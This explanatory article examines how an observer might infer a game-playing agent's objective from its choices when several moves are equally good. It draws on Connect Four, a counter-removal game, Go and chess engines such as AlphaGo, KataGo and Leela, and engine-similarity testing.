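# Inferring an agent's objective from its choices in games with many optimal moves

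## What would it take to read a player's goal from its moves?

Inferring an objective from choices means watching what an agent does and working back to what it is trying to bring about. Economists do this when they estimate a shopper's preferences from purchases. Machine-learning researchers do it with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program searches for a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour. Board games are convenient for studying the problem because the positions and legal moves are public, the player usually has a definite aim, and for small games a computer can work out perfect play from every position. But perfect play may not reveal the aim, because several moves in a position are often equally good. The player's choice among them may reflect a further goal or only the order in which a program lists its moves.

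### The Connect Four question

In 2011 a reader of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, posed the problem using Connect Four. Two players take turns dropping coloured pieces into a grid seven columns wide and six rows high, and the first to line up four wins. Suppose an observer does not know what counts as winning, but watches an optimal player long enough to map out the game tree and the move the player chooses in each position. Could the observer deduce that the goal was four in a row?

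A reader raised the question under *Secrets of the eliminati*, a post that discusses a "blue-minimizing" robot with no goal written in its program. The reader thought the answer was important because, if observers can recover goals from behaviour, they can test people, animals and programs for hidden ones. Failure would mean that observers cannot recover a goal even in a simple game whose players have one by construction.

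One reply proposed listing the possible goals from simplest to most complex, working out the play each would produce, and checking which one matches the tree. The questioner accepted this as "computationally awful for anything complicated, but possible in principle for simple games". The order matters because more than one goal will usually match. For example, the goal of making exactly the observed moves matches any tree.

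Another commenter preferred to look at how games end. In Connect Four games that aren't drawn, only the final move completes a line of four, so an observer could be fairly confident that four in a row ends the game. The commenter left whether it wins or loses the game as "an exercise for the reader", but others in the thread doubted that this was a small matter. One pointed out that Jenga players try to put off the event that ends the game for as long as possible. The thread also included a warning that an apparent goal might be only a step towards another one, and a complaint that people hardly ever play optimally.

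Searching for simple goals works in practice, up to a point. Kaiser, in *Learning Games from Videos Guided by Descriptive Complexity*, built a system that learned Connect Four from short videos of play. It looked for a logical formula that was true of every winning position and no others, trying formulas with few variables and little nesting first. The formula it found describes three successive steps from one yellow piece to the next along a column, a row or a diagonal, which makes four in a row. Learning it took 98 seconds on a laptop. But Kaiser had already sorted the videos into wins for the first player, wins for the second and games nobody had won, so the system did not have to work out that the pattern was good for whoever made it.

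That fact is hard to infer from endings alone. One of the LessWrong commenters made a note to try Connect Four with the winning condition reversed, and Steele and Larremore (2024) have since solved that game in *Misère Connect Four is Solved*. The second player wins it by always dropping a piece on top of the one the first player has just dropped, which takes every even-numbered row. The first player then gets only odd-numbered rows and has to complete a horizontal four by move 37 at the latest. In the ordinary game, the first player can force a four and win. So under perfect play the first player makes four in a row in both versions, even though this wins the ordinary game and loses the reversed one.

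The moves before the end are more helpful. In ordinary Connect Four, according to Middlesex University's *Proving Always Wins*, the first player wins only by opening in the centre column. Opening in either column next to it draws, and the other four lose. In the reversed game every opening loses, so all seven are equally good for a player who cares only about the result. A perfect player who opens at the edge therefore cannot be playing ordinary Connect Four, but one who opens in the centre could be playing either game.

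How much of the game tree the observer has also matters. Steele and Larremore use Victor Allis's classification of solved games. An ultra-weak solution establishes who wins from the starting position, a weak solution gives one player a method for getting that result, and a strong solution gives perfect play from every legal position. The LessWrong question assumes the observer has a strong solution. John Tromp produced one for Connect Four around 1995. The standard board has 4,531,985,219,092 possible positions, and anyone who watches actual games will see very few of them.

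Another reason goals are harder to observe than rules is that play doesn't regularly test a guess about the goal. Each move shows the observer a bit more of how the game works, so what happens on the board soon contradicts a wrong guess about the rules. *Twin* (2026) describes this asymmetry in grid games that come with no instructions. Its program can test its model of the game against every step it takes, but has to treat the winning condition as a hypothesis. A language model had similar trouble in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026). Given only sequences of actions and observations with the names removed, it recovered the structure of the environments, but in a grid world called Corners it confused or swapped the agent and the goal in most runs.

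### States, moves and values

The terms used to state the problem exactly come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to collect reward. The definitions below follow Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*.

- A **state** is the situation the agent faces. In Connect Four it consists of the pieces on the board and whose turn it is.
- A **move**, or action, takes the agent from one state to the next, sometimes with an element of chance. The states, the legal moves and their consequences together make up the **environment**.
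- A **reward function** gives a number to each state or move. The agent tries to make the total over time as large as possible.
- A **discount factor**, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. A reward that is n moves away counts for γⁿ times its face value. With γ = 1 the delay makes no difference.
- A **policy** is the rule that determines which move the agent makes in each state, or with what probability it makes each one.

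*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the value of a move as the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it makes that move and then follows a given policy. A perfect agent evaluates each move assuming it will play perfectly afterward, and picks one with the highest value. If two moves tie for the highest value, the reward function doesn't determine which of them the agent will make.

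An opponent complicates this, since the opponent, in the words of a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, "can do whatever it wants and mess up our plan". The usual remedy is to assume the worst. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, let V(s) be the value of state s to the player whose turn it is. That player makes a move a, collects the reward r(s, a), and leaves the opponent in a new state s′ that is worth V(s′) to the opponent. Best play then satisfies

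V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) − γV(s′) ].

To use the formula, start from the positions where the game is over, give them the value 0, and work backwards.

### Objective, evaluation function and tie-breaking rule

A record of moves combines three things that an observer needs to separate. One is the *objective*, which is what the player is trying to bring about. In ordinary Connect Four, the objective is to line up four pieces before the opponent does.

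A program that cannot search to the end of a game needs an *evaluation function*, which estimates how good a position is. Toss, the general game-playing program that Kaiser's system feeds into, derives its estimate from the objective. In Breakthrough, where White wins by getting a piece to the last row, Toss expands that goal into a chain of smaller conditions, counts how many a position meets, and takes a weighted sum of the counts. An observer might easily mistake this estimate for the goal and conclude that White likes advanced pieces for their own sake.

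Two players with the same goal can play differently if one searches deeper. In a programming exercise in Justin Math's *Reduced Search Depth and Heuristic Evaluation for Connect Four*, students build two noughts-and-crosses players that both aim to win and estimate positions with the same evaluation function. The first searches nine moves ahead, which covers the whole game, so it reaches the real results and doesn't need the estimate. It should tie every game against a perfect player. The second searches two moves ahead and should play worse.

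A player's *tie-breaking rule* determines which move it picks when several serve its objective equally well. Connect 4 Solver's *Rules of the Game* describes a program that computes the exact outcome of any position. The program gives winning moves positive scores and losing moves negative ones, with the size of the score depending on how soon the game will end, so it recommends the fastest win. The rules of Connect Four don't reward a fast win over a slow one, so the preference for speed comes from the programmer.

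A preference for speed can be part of a player's objective or only a way to break ties between moves that are equally likely to win. If speed only breaks ties, the player will never accept a smaller chance of winning in exchange for a shorter game, but it might if speed is part of the objective. To tell which is true, an observer needs a position where shortening the game lowers the chance of winning, and some games contain no such position.

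### The counter game

One such game is small enough to work through by hand. Two players take turns removing 1 or 3 counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

Both legal moves remove an odd number, so each move changes the pile from odd to even or from even to odd. A player who starts from an odd pile will face odd piles for the rest of the game, while the opponent faces even ones. Zero is even, so only the player facing odd piles can empty the pile, and that player wins whatever moves either player makes.

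In every position, therefore, all the moves are tied, both for a player who cares only about winning and for one who wants to lose. An observer with a complete record of play from piles of every size could not tell these two players apart.

Now give the player something more to want. A *quick winner* wants to win in as few moves as possible, against an opponent who drags the game out. A *collector* wants to finish with the largest possible lead in counters, against an opponent who tries to keep that lead down. The formula for best play covers all of these players:

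- For the plain winner, taking the last counter earns 1, every other move earns 0, and γ = 1.
- For the quick winner the rewards are the same but γ is below 1, so that an early win is worth more than a late one.
- For the collector each move earns the number of counters taken, and γ = 1.

An agent rewarded only for winning will still prefer to win quickly if its discount factor is 0.9, so a preference for speed need not come from the reward function.

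Mathematicians have studied both of the more demanding players. The *remoteness* of a position is the length of the game from there if the winner plays to finish quickly and the loser plays to delay. *A remoteness formula for generalized Wythoff games* (Sánchez Galán and Xu, 2026) traces the concept to a 1966 paper by Smith. A finished game has remoteness 0. The remoteness of a winning position is one more than the lowest remoteness among the losing positions the player can leave for the opponent. The remoteness of a losing position is one more than the highest among all the positions the player can move to. For piles of 3, 5 and 7, this gives 1, 3 and 3 moves, counting both players.

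*Cumulative subtraction games* (Cohensius, Larsson and colleagues, 2018) analyses a family of games that includes the collector's game. The best lead o(x) from a pile of x counters is the largest value of s − o(x − s), where s is the number taken. For piles of 3, 5 and 7, the best leads are 3, 3 and 1.

The table shows what each move leads to when both sides play their best afterwards.

| Pile | Plain winner | Quick winner: total moves if it takes 1 or 3 | Collector: final lead if it takes 1 or 3 |
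|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | tied | 3 or 1: must take 3 | +1 or +3: must take 3 |
| 5 | tied | 3 or 3: tied | −1 or +3: must take 3 |
| 7 | tied | 5 or 3: must take 3 | +1 or +1: tied |

At 3 the player can finish at once, and doing so is both the fastest win and the biggest haul.

At 5, taking 3 leaves 2 counters. The opponent can take only 1, and the player takes the last, finishing with 4 counters to the opponent's 1. Taking 1 instead leaves 4, the opponent takes 3, and the player takes the last. This also wins in three moves, so both moves are equally good for the quick winner, but the collector finishes with only 2 counters to the opponent's 3.

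At 7, taking 3 leaves 4, and the player will finish on the next turn whatever the opponent does. Taking 1 leaves 6. A delaying opponent then takes 1, which leaves the player at 5, and the game lasts five moves in all. The collector's opponent would instead take 3 from the 6, and the player would take the remaining 3 and end one counter ahead. Taking 3 at the start also ends one counter ahead, since the opponent replies by taking 3 and leaves the last counter.

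Suppose an observer knows that the player is perfect and has one of these three goals. Taking 1 from a pile of 5 rules out the collector, and taking 1 from a pile of 7 rules out the quick winner, so a player that does both must be the plain winner.

Taking 3 does not rule out any of the three goals at these piles or at larger odd piles. Cohensius and colleagues prove that when the larger of two permitted moves is at least twice the smaller, taking the larger one is always optimal for a collector. By the remoteness rule, taking 3 is also optimal for the quick winner at every odd pile. A player who takes 3 from every odd pile could therefore have any of the three goals.

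Losing positions can reveal more about a player's goal than winning ones. At a pile of 6, the quick winner must take 1, because the discounted reward also makes it prefer to lose late. The collector must take 3, which leaves it level on counters instead of two behind. An observer who only sees the player win will miss this difference.

Even a player that consistently chooses the fastest win may care only about winning, if it learned the game where moves could fail. Sánchez Galán and Xu consider games in which every attempted move fails with some fixed probability and a failure passes the turn. They prove that a player who cares only about winning must then play exactly the moves that win fastest or, in a losing position, delay defeat longest. In the counter game, when half of all attempts fail, a player at 7 wins about 51.9% of the time by trying to take 3 and about 49.4% by trying to take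 1.

A long run of 3s may have no goal behind it. If the observer assumes that a plain winner tosses a fair coin between tied moves, ten 3s in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024 and are strong evidence that the player is not a plain winner. But if a plain winner habitually takes as many counters as it can, the same ten moves are expected. Cohensius and colleagues define the larger of two moves as optimal when both give the same final lead, because a unique answer makes their proofs easier. A collector programmed from that definition would always take 3 from a pile of 7, although taking 1 would serve it equally well.

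## When several moves win, which one do game programs choose?

Programmers set a game program's goal, so its games show what a player with a known goal does when several moves serve that goal equally well. The best-known case comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and the one who occupies and surrounds more points at the end wins. White moves second and receives bonus points called komi, typically 7.5, where the half point prevents ties. A win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty.

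### Points left on the board

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman Go program, often gave away points in endgames it had already won, but never enough to lose. Michael Redmond, a professional player who reviewed AlphaGo's games against itself on YouTube, often found the winning side 1.5 or 2.5 points ahead with twenty moves to go, but only half a point ahead at the end. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato et al., 2019) cites moves 210 and 214 of one annotated game as examples, and reports similar moves in many of the AlphaGo games that didn't end in resignation.

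They attribute this to the reward. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on wins and losses, so its network learned to estimate the chance of winning and its search looked for the move with the highest chance. Once every sensible move wins, the estimates are all close to 100%, and nothing favours the move that keeps more points. AlphaGo is then in the same position as the plain winner in the counter game.

To change this, Morandin and colleagues built SAI (Sensible Artificial Intelligence). For each position, its network estimates the expected lead in points and a steepness β, which is high when the result is nearly settled. If the program had x extra points, its chance of winning would be

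1 / (1 + exp(−β(lead + x))).

Suppose β is 10, which is about as high as it gets, and SAI is choosing between a move that keeps a lead of 2.5 points and one that keeps 0.5. With x = 0, the chances of winning are practically 100% and 99.3%, and small errors in the estimates could hide the difference. If SAI calculates the chances as if it had to give back two points, they become 99.3% and almost zero. SAI uses these imaginary handicaps when it is ahead, and users can set their size.

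Two strong amateurs looked for wasteful moves by the winner in 40 games without knowing which program had played. SAI, set to seek points, had won 20 of the games, and Leela Zero had won the other 20, all against the same weaker network. Leela Zero is an open-source version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor. The amateurs found no wasteful moves in 18 of SAI's games and 11 of Leela Zero's. SAI won by an average of 16.0 points and Leela Zero by 6.3.

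Trying to win by more points can make a program win less often. At the most extreme setting, SAI treats every position as if the game were level. When it played White against the same weak network at this setting, its average margin was 23.7 points larger than with no handicap, but its win rate fell from 97.2% to 80.8%. When it played Black against an equal opponent, its win rate fell from 30.0% to 0.5%. A milder setting, which averages over handicaps from zero up to the one that levels the game, lowered Black's win rate against an equal opponent to 11.5%. But when SAI used the milder setting only in positions where its chance of winning was above 70%, Black won 32.0% of games. A player that seeks extra points only when it is fairly sure of winning is therefore much closer to one that only tries to win than a player that always seeks them.

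KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines the two aims in one formula. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, defines the value of finishing x points ahead as

sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b),

where sign(x) is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, b is the width of the board, and x₀ is the score the network expects when the search begins. In KataGo's main training run, c started at 0.5 and dropped to 0.4 after two days. On a full-size board with c at 0.4, one certain point above the expected score adds about 0.013. A win is worth 2 more than a loss, so KataGo should accept a fall of about 0.7 percentage points in its winning chance to gain that point. The arctangent flattens out, which keeps the program from gambling on huge margins.

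A program rewarded only for its score plays differently from one rewarded for winning. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, trained a version of Leela Zero on a 9×9 board to predict the final margin instead of the winner. It lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur, although it had a clear advantage in several of them. In balanced positions it repeatedly tried to increase its lead when it could have settled for a narrow win, and lost as a result. This was partly because the program was weak, since its training stalled well below SAI's level. But the reward also encourages such gambles because the search averages over outcomes, as Morandin, Amato and colleagues explain in *SAI*, an earlier paper on 7×7 Go. A plan that wins by 40 points a fifth of the time and otherwise loses by 5 has an average margin of +4, which is higher than the +0.5 from a certain half-point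 win.

### Three ways to be perfect at chess

Chess has no margin of victory, but players can still disagree about which winning move is best. A *tablebase* gives the result under perfect play of every position with few pieces, and researchers have completed them for up to seven pieces. Some tablebases also measure progress towards the win, but they measure it in different ways.

The simplest measure is whether the game is won, drawn or lost. A second is the number of moves to checkmate when the winner plays for the fastest mate and the loser delays it as long as possible, like remoteness in the counter game. A third is the number of moves until the next capture or pawn move. It exists because the fifty-move rule lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A player who always makes the next capture or pawn move as soon as possible, while keeping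 the win, will avoid that draw whenever it can be avoided.

Suppose White has a king on c6, a rook on b1 and a pawn on h2, Black has only a king on a8, and it is White's turn.

| Measure | White's best moves |
|---|---|
| Result only | 22 of the 23 legal moves |
| Moves to checkmate | King to c7 |
| Moves to the next capture or pawn move | Pawn to h3 or h4 |

Every move wins except rook to b7, which leaves Black with no legal move and so draws by stalemate. King to c7 forces Black's king to a7, and the rook then mates on a1. The pawn moves are best by the third measure because they restart the fifty-move count at once, even though they delay the mate.

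A program that follows the third measure can keep pushing the pawn until it becomes a queen, and an observer might conclude that its objective is to get a queen. A program that follows only the result might move its rook back and forth for a while. All three programs aim to win, and each plays perfectly by its own measure.

The rules also affect which moves are tied. The release notes for Stockfish 17.1, a version of the leading conventional chess engine, mention "cursed" tablebase wins, which are wins only when the fifty-move rule does not apply.

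### Why some programs wander when they are winning

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned chess from the same kind of reward as AlphaGo, and open-source programs have copied its design. A mate in three and a mate in thirty earn the same reward. In *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, one user argued that if early wins mattered, the scoring would award 1 point for winning in 100 moves, 1.1 for winning in 90 and so on, and the program would learn to mate sooner. In the counter game, a program cannot wander without bringing the game closer to its end, because every move shrinks the pile.

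*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a program that plays chess without searching ahead, using a network trained to predict Stockfish's evaluations. Stockfish reports how many moves a forced mate will take, but the program's makers converted every forced mate to a 100% chance of winning. The program also has no memory of its earlier moves, so in a won position it may start one winning plan, switch to another on the next turn, and end up drawing or even losing. Its makers added a rule for positions where the five best moves all score above 99%. If Stockfish confirms the scores, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish rates highest.

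When several moves win, they are equally good for a perfect player, but not for one that sometimes blunders. A player that sometimes blunders has a reason to finish quickly, as do the players in Sánchez Galán and Xu's games with unreliable moves.

Users noticed similar behaviour in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program in the style of AlphaZero. In another TalkChess thread, *Leela endgame training?*, one user complained that it played a basic queen ending "in a completely aimless manner" despite having access to tablebases, and wondered if the tablebase code was faulty. The code may have been working correctly. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, the program has an option to consider only the winning moves that lead soonest to a capture or pawn move, but it is off by default, so the tablebases identify the winning moves without helping the program choose among them.

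In May 2020, Leela Chess Zero introduced a network output that predicts how many moves are left in the game. The announcement, *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020), said that this would let the search take shorter routes to a win, "hopefully reducing 'shuffling'", but gave no figures. The search scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. By default, once the score is above 0.80, the search adds a bonus of up to 0.03 to moves that should shorten the game. When the program is losing, the bonus goes to moves that should prolong the game.

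Leela therefore no longer plays purely to win. It will pick a much shorter route over one that scores 0.02 higher, so length can affect its choice even when scores are not tied. The strength of this preference is adjustable. In the final of season 21 of TCEC, a championship for chess engines, Leela Chess Zero used a higher maximum bonus of 0.1, with each move saved worth 0.0088. An observer who estimated Leela's preference for short games from that match would get the wrong figure for the default version.

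### Leela and KataGo against perfect solvers

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) of the University of Alberta compared Leela Chess Zero with perfect play in nine endgames with three or four pieces. They tested an early, weak network and a much stronger one on every distinct legal position where the choice of move could affect the result, about 20.7 million positions. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

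| Mistakes | Network alone | With a search of 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network | 2,062,448 | 171,949 |
| Strong network | 47,586 | 714 |

The strong network with search made about one mistake in every 29,000 positions, so it was almost perfect by the first of the three measures. But any move that kept the result counted as correct, even if it took Leela further from mate. Haque and colleagues left for future work how often that happens and whether the fifty-move rule would then turn Leela's win into a draw.

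In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller extended the comparison to Stockfish and to some five-piece endgames. With no search, Stockfish's network erred in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela's.

Some of these errors look like preferences. In won positions with a queen and rook against a lone pawn, 87% of the Stockfish network's mistakes came when the pawn was under attack, compared with 57.5% of its correct moves. The network probably misjudges these positions, but an observer might conclude that Stockfish is reluctant to take pawns. Sadmine and colleagues did not retest this endgame with search, but searching 400 positions sharply reduced both programs' errors in the four-piece endgames they did retest.

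In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested the Go program KataGo on endgame puzzles that an exact solver can solve completely. Playing against the solver, KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of matches on one set of puzzles and in every match on a second, easier set.

Husna and Müller also checked how often KataGo found the move with the best *incentive*, a measure from combinatorial game theory of how much a move improves the position. A move whose incentive beats all the others is certain to be optimal, but other moves may lead to the same final score. In 345 positions from the easier set, KataGo with a short search chose the best-incentive move 73.8% of the time, yet every move it chose was optimal. Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo concentrates on finding any win. But the moves it chose instead of the best-incentive move lost no points, so they are not evidence that it is indifferent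 to points.

KataGo made real mistakes in the 22 textbook problems behind the puzzles, each of which White can win by exactly half a point. Its strong network with a short search found a correct move in 73.6% of attempts, and longer searches sometimes did worse. In one problem only one move wins, but KataGo suggested three others in different searches and put White's chances of winning below 40% for every move it considered.

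### What breaks a tie inside a program

The simplest tie-breaker is the order in which a program lists its moves. Suppose a plain winner in the counter game checks taking 1, then taking 3, and stores the best move so far. If its code replaces the stored move only when the next one is strictly better, it will take 1 from every odd pile. If the code also replaces it when the next one is equally good, it will take 3 wherever it can. The two versions have the same objective and differ only in whether they compare moves with ">" or "≥", but the first version's moves fit only the plain winner's goal, while the second's fit all three goals in the counter game.

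This example also shows that, whatever the tie-breaker is, a perfect player's move must be optimal for its objective. An observer can therefore rule out every objective for which the move is a mistake, but can't infer anything from the player passing over another move, because that move could have been just as good.

AlphaZero-style programs usually play the move their search visits most often. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how this works in Leela Chess Zero. The network gives each legal move a prior, a probability reflecting how promising the move looks before any search. The search then visits a move more often if it has a high prior or a good predicted outcome. Wu notes that when the predicted outcomes are equal, visits are roughly proportional to the priors. With priors of 51% and 49%, a thousand visits would split about 510 to 490,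 and the program would play the first move every time.

A slight preference like this can last, because these programs train their networks to reproduce the visit counts from earlier searches. If two moves are equal, the game results don't push the network away from the one it already prefers. Morandin and colleagues trained SAI twice from scratch on the 9×9 board. The two final networks preferred different opening moves, yet both estimated that 7 points of komi would make the game fair. Habits like these may help identify a program, but here they don't reflect different objectives, because both runs had the same one. A strong habit can even outweigh a real difference in value, as when Leela's network, playing without search, prefers a quiet move to a winning sacrifice that its own outcome estimate rates higher.

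The search can also favour moves that give the opponent more ways to go wrong. The forum user Werewolf (2024), in *Is it fair to say Lc0's search is based on the assumption*, passed on this explanation of Leela's play from the project's chat channel. The preference arises because the search averages over the opponent's replies. Suppose one move leaves the opponent a reply that draws and a reply that loses, while another leaves two replies that both draw. The two moves are equal against a perfect opponent, but the first has a better average until the search has concentrated on the drawing reply. An observer could mistake this for a deliberate attempt to set traps.

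Random choice is easier to recognise, provided the same position comes up many times. To vary their games, programs often pick their opening moves at random, with more-visited moves more likely. Some randomness is unintentional. Leela's choices can vary between runs when it uses several processor threads, so Haque and colleagues ran it on one. If a program switches between two moves in the same position, it probably rates them about equally, but a random choice can also pick a worse move.

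Finally, the programmers may have added a second objective. Examples are Leela's bonus for short wins and KataGo's tiny bias towards passing when playing on would not change the score, which ends games sooner. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) describes another Leela setting, called contempt, that adjusts its evaluations for the difference in strength between the players. With contempt on, Leela may avoid a draw against a weak opponent but accept the same draw against a strong one.

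A program with a second objective should favour the same kind of outcome in many unrelated positions, which a program following a rule based on move order would do only by coincidence. Learned habits are harder to rule out because they can also produce a consistent pattern, such as favouring quiet moves.

### Does wasting points show that a player does not want them?

The inference is strong when the player is skilled and the position is fully settled. Taking an extra point then doesn't lower the chance of winning, so a player who gave points any weight would take it. The only remaining doubt is whether the player could see the point, and SAI's experiments suggest that strong networks can. Playing White against the weak network with no imaginary handicap, SAI won 97.2% of games, by 7.5 points on average. With the milder points-seeking setting, the same networks won 96.5%, by 16.6 points on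 average. The extra points had been available at almost no risk, and SAI had passed them up because its objective gave them no weight.

A program whose objective ignores the margin will often win by half a point, because it can lose points freely until losing another would lose the game. So finishing half a point ahead doesn't show that AlphaGo was aiming for narrow wins. Leela Zero, which has the same kind of reward as AlphaGo, won by 6.3 points on average in the blind test, whereas a program aiming for narrow wins would have given up most of those points.

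In an unsettled position the inference is much weaker, because giving up points can make a win safer. By the estimate above, KataGo should give up a guaranteed point if this raises its chance of winning by more than about 0.7 percentage points. An observer who saw only the lost point would also need to know KataGo's estimate of the alternative's risk, which might be wrong.

In the half-point problems, dropping a single point loses the game. A player who wanted only to win would have kept that point, so KataGo's failures there must be misjudgements.

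The opposite inference, that a player who wastes nothing must value points, is weaker still. In the blind test, the amateurs found no wasteful moves in 90% of the games won by the points-seeking program and 55% of those won by the program whose only objective was to win. If those rates held in general, a game with no wasteful moves would favour the points-seeking program by only about 1.6 to 1, while a game with at least one would favour the other program by 4.5 to 1. These figures are imprecise, since the test used only 20 games from each program. The two programs also differed in their networks.

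## Can move choices identify the player, and does that reveal its goal?

An observer can tell apart two programs with the same objective if their habits differ. Chess programmers do this to find engines that may be copies of others, and researchers have recognised human players in a similar way. Nearly all of these players are trying to win, yet their moves differ, so these studies are a good check on how closely a player's pattern of moves, or *fingerprint*, is related to its objective.

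### How testers compare chess engines

Don Dailey, one of the programmers of the chess engine Komodo, told in TalkChess' *Similarity Detector Available* how an incident at a tournament gave him the idea. Someone had entered what was supposed to be a heavily modified version of Crafty, an open-source engine, and it was doing unusually well. Crafty's author, Robert Hyatt, compared its moves with Crafty's and thought too many were the same. Dailey wrote a tool to automate the comparison. The first version used 2,000 positions. A later one, Sim03, uses 8,238 and works like this:

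1. Give an engine each position and a short time to think, such as a tenth of a second.
2. Record the move it chooses.
3. Repeat this with a second engine.
4. Count the positions in which both engines chose the same move, and express the count as a percentage.

An engine can choose different moves in the same position because of small differences in timing or because it runs on several processor cores. In one TalkChess discussion, versions of the engine Toga chose the same move again in about 98% of positions. In another thread, Houdini, running on two cores, did so in only 68%.

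If a position has only one good move, every strong engine will find it, so their agreement reveals nothing about how they work. Dailey therefore removed about 2,000 positions in which all engines tended to choose the same move. Positions with several good moves are more useful because the choice depends on small differences between the engines' evaluation functions.

Dailey tested this by giving an engine ten times as long to think and by switching off a major search technique in Komodo. Neither change affected the match rates much. The closest matches to Stockfish 1.9 were the four versions before it, even though Stockfish had become much stronger in the meantime. He tentatively concluded that the evaluation function matters far more than the search.

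Deep search can still hide the differences. If two engines could search to the end of the game, they would both find the winning moves and differ only in how they break ties. The 2019 Similarity Report on rebel13.nl, the website of the chess programmer Ed Schröder, argues that engines have become more likely to agree on moves as their searches have deepened. To counter this, Schröder ran SIMEX, the successor to Sim03, with every engine limited to looking one move ahead. This leaves the choice almost entirely to the evaluation function.

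The report compared 135 engines in this way, which gave about 9,000 pairs. Independent engines typically agreed in 35–40% of positions. Two engines choosing at random among the same three moves would agree a third of the time, so the report suggests that the positions have about three sensible moves on average. In an earlier test that let engines search, average agreement was 46%. The two tests used different engines, but the higher agreement with search is consistent with Schröder's argument.

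Levene and Bar-Ilan (2005) gave Fritz and Junior, two leading engines of the time, 15 and then 30 minutes to search each position and found that their choices still differed substantially.

These are some of the match rates from the Similarity Report:

| Engines compared | Same move |
|---|---|
| Fire 7.1 and Stockfish 7 | 78% |
| Stockfish versions one year apart | 74% |
| Shredder 13 and Stockfish 7 | 65% |
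| Toga 3.0 and Fruit 2.1, its open-source ancestor | 64% |
| Fruit 2.3 and Fruit 2.1 | 59% |
| Stockfish versions five years apart | 50% |
| Stockfish versions nine years apart | 39% |

The figures for Stockfish assume one new version a year. After nine years of development, an engine's moves match those of its original version no more closely than they match those of an unrelated engine.

Testers had settled on 60% as the level at which to suspect copying, though some had wanted 55% and others 65%. Fruit 2.3 falls just below that level even though it descends directly from Fruit 2.1. A low match rate therefore can't rule out copying, as a TalkChess user pointed out when Dailey released his tool.

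A fingerprint can also change abruptly. Shredder 12 did not resemble any other engine in the report. Shredder 13 was 325 rating points stronger, and its agreement with Stockfish had risen from 45% to 65%. The report attributes the increased similarity to programmers taking ideas from stronger evaluation functions.

Whittington and Schröder's *Similarity Report 2019 Addendum* repeated the test with 160,000 new positions, divided into four phases of the game, to check that the results did not depend on Dailey's choice of positions. The main patterns held. For example, Komodo's match with Stockfish jumped by about 15 percentage points at Komodo 9 in each phase. In December 2021, rebel13.nl (2021) tested 25 engines with neural-network evaluation functions and reported no surprises.

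### The dispute over Rybka and Fruit

Hyatt expected people to misuse the match rates. He argued that if testers compare enough programs, some unrelated pair will match closely, just as two people in a fairly small group will often share a birthday. Adam Hair, who ran many of the tests, replied with a calculation that assumed unrelated engines agree in 65% of positions and testers suspect any pair above 70%. With 100 positions, comparing one engine with five others would produce a false alarm 55% of the time. With 1,000 positions the risk falls to 0.23%, and with 8,000 it is almost zero.

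This deals with luck in the choice of positions, but not with the possibility that two programmers have independently written engines that really play alike. Dailey thought that a thousand independent programs would surely include such a pair.

In the best-known dispute, critics accused the author of Rybka, once the world champion chess program, of copying from another program, Fruit. In *Pairwise Analysis of Chess Engine Move Selections*, Hair first chose 37 engines that didn't closely resemble one another. He gave weaker engines more time, doubling it for every 100 rating points, to reduce the effect of differences in strength. The 666 pairs chose the same move in 45.71% of positions on average, with a standard deviation of 2.31 percentage points. Rybka 1.0 Beta and Fruit 2.1 agreed in 56.85%, which Hair calculated to be 4.68 standard deviations above average. If the match rates of unrelated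 engines follow a bell curve, fewer than one pair in 15,000 should be that far from the average.

*Adam Hair's article on Pairwise comparison of engines* reports that two analysts drew opposite conclusions from the similarity data. Miguel Ballicora arranged the engines in a family tree, using methods that biologists apply to species, and concluded that Rybka and Fruit were not unreasonably similar. Mark Watkins refined Hair's method and found that early versions of Rybka "show abnormally large move-matching with Fruit 2.1".

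Much of the disagreement depends on which engines one compares Rybka and Fruit with. They were far more alike than most pairs of unrelated engines, but much less alike than Loop 2007 and Fruit or Houdini 1.00 and RobboLito, pairs that each agreed in 71% of positions. Hair thought the data showed only that Fruit had influenced Rybka. He wrote that someone who already suspected copying would become more suspicious, but someone looking for copies among all the engines would start with other pairs.

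Hair described his figures as "no proof of anything" and advised readers to ignore borderline cases. He noticed that nearly every group of similar engines included an open-source one, which suggests that ideas had spread from the public code. In a repeat study, *Pairwise Analysis of Chess Engine Move Selections Revisited*, he proposed using the test as a filter alongside other tests. The Chessprogramming wiki also describes it as a screening that should lead to further investigation.

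A high match rate has several possible explanations. Onno, an engine by Onno Garms, matched Fruit in 68% of positions. Garms replied to Hair that he had studied Fruit's code and then written a new engine from scratch, using many similar algorithms but none of the code. Another programmer, Jan Brouwer, suggested on TalkChess that someone could imitate a rival engine by watching how it behaves, without seeing its code. This would also raise the match rate.

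### Recognising human players

Individual people also have distinctive patterns in their moves. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) started with Maia, a neural network that predicts the moves of a typical human player at a given level. They made 400 copies and trained each one further on the games of a different amateur who had played at least 20,000 games on the website Lichess. On average, a copy predicted its own player's moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best general version of Maia did.

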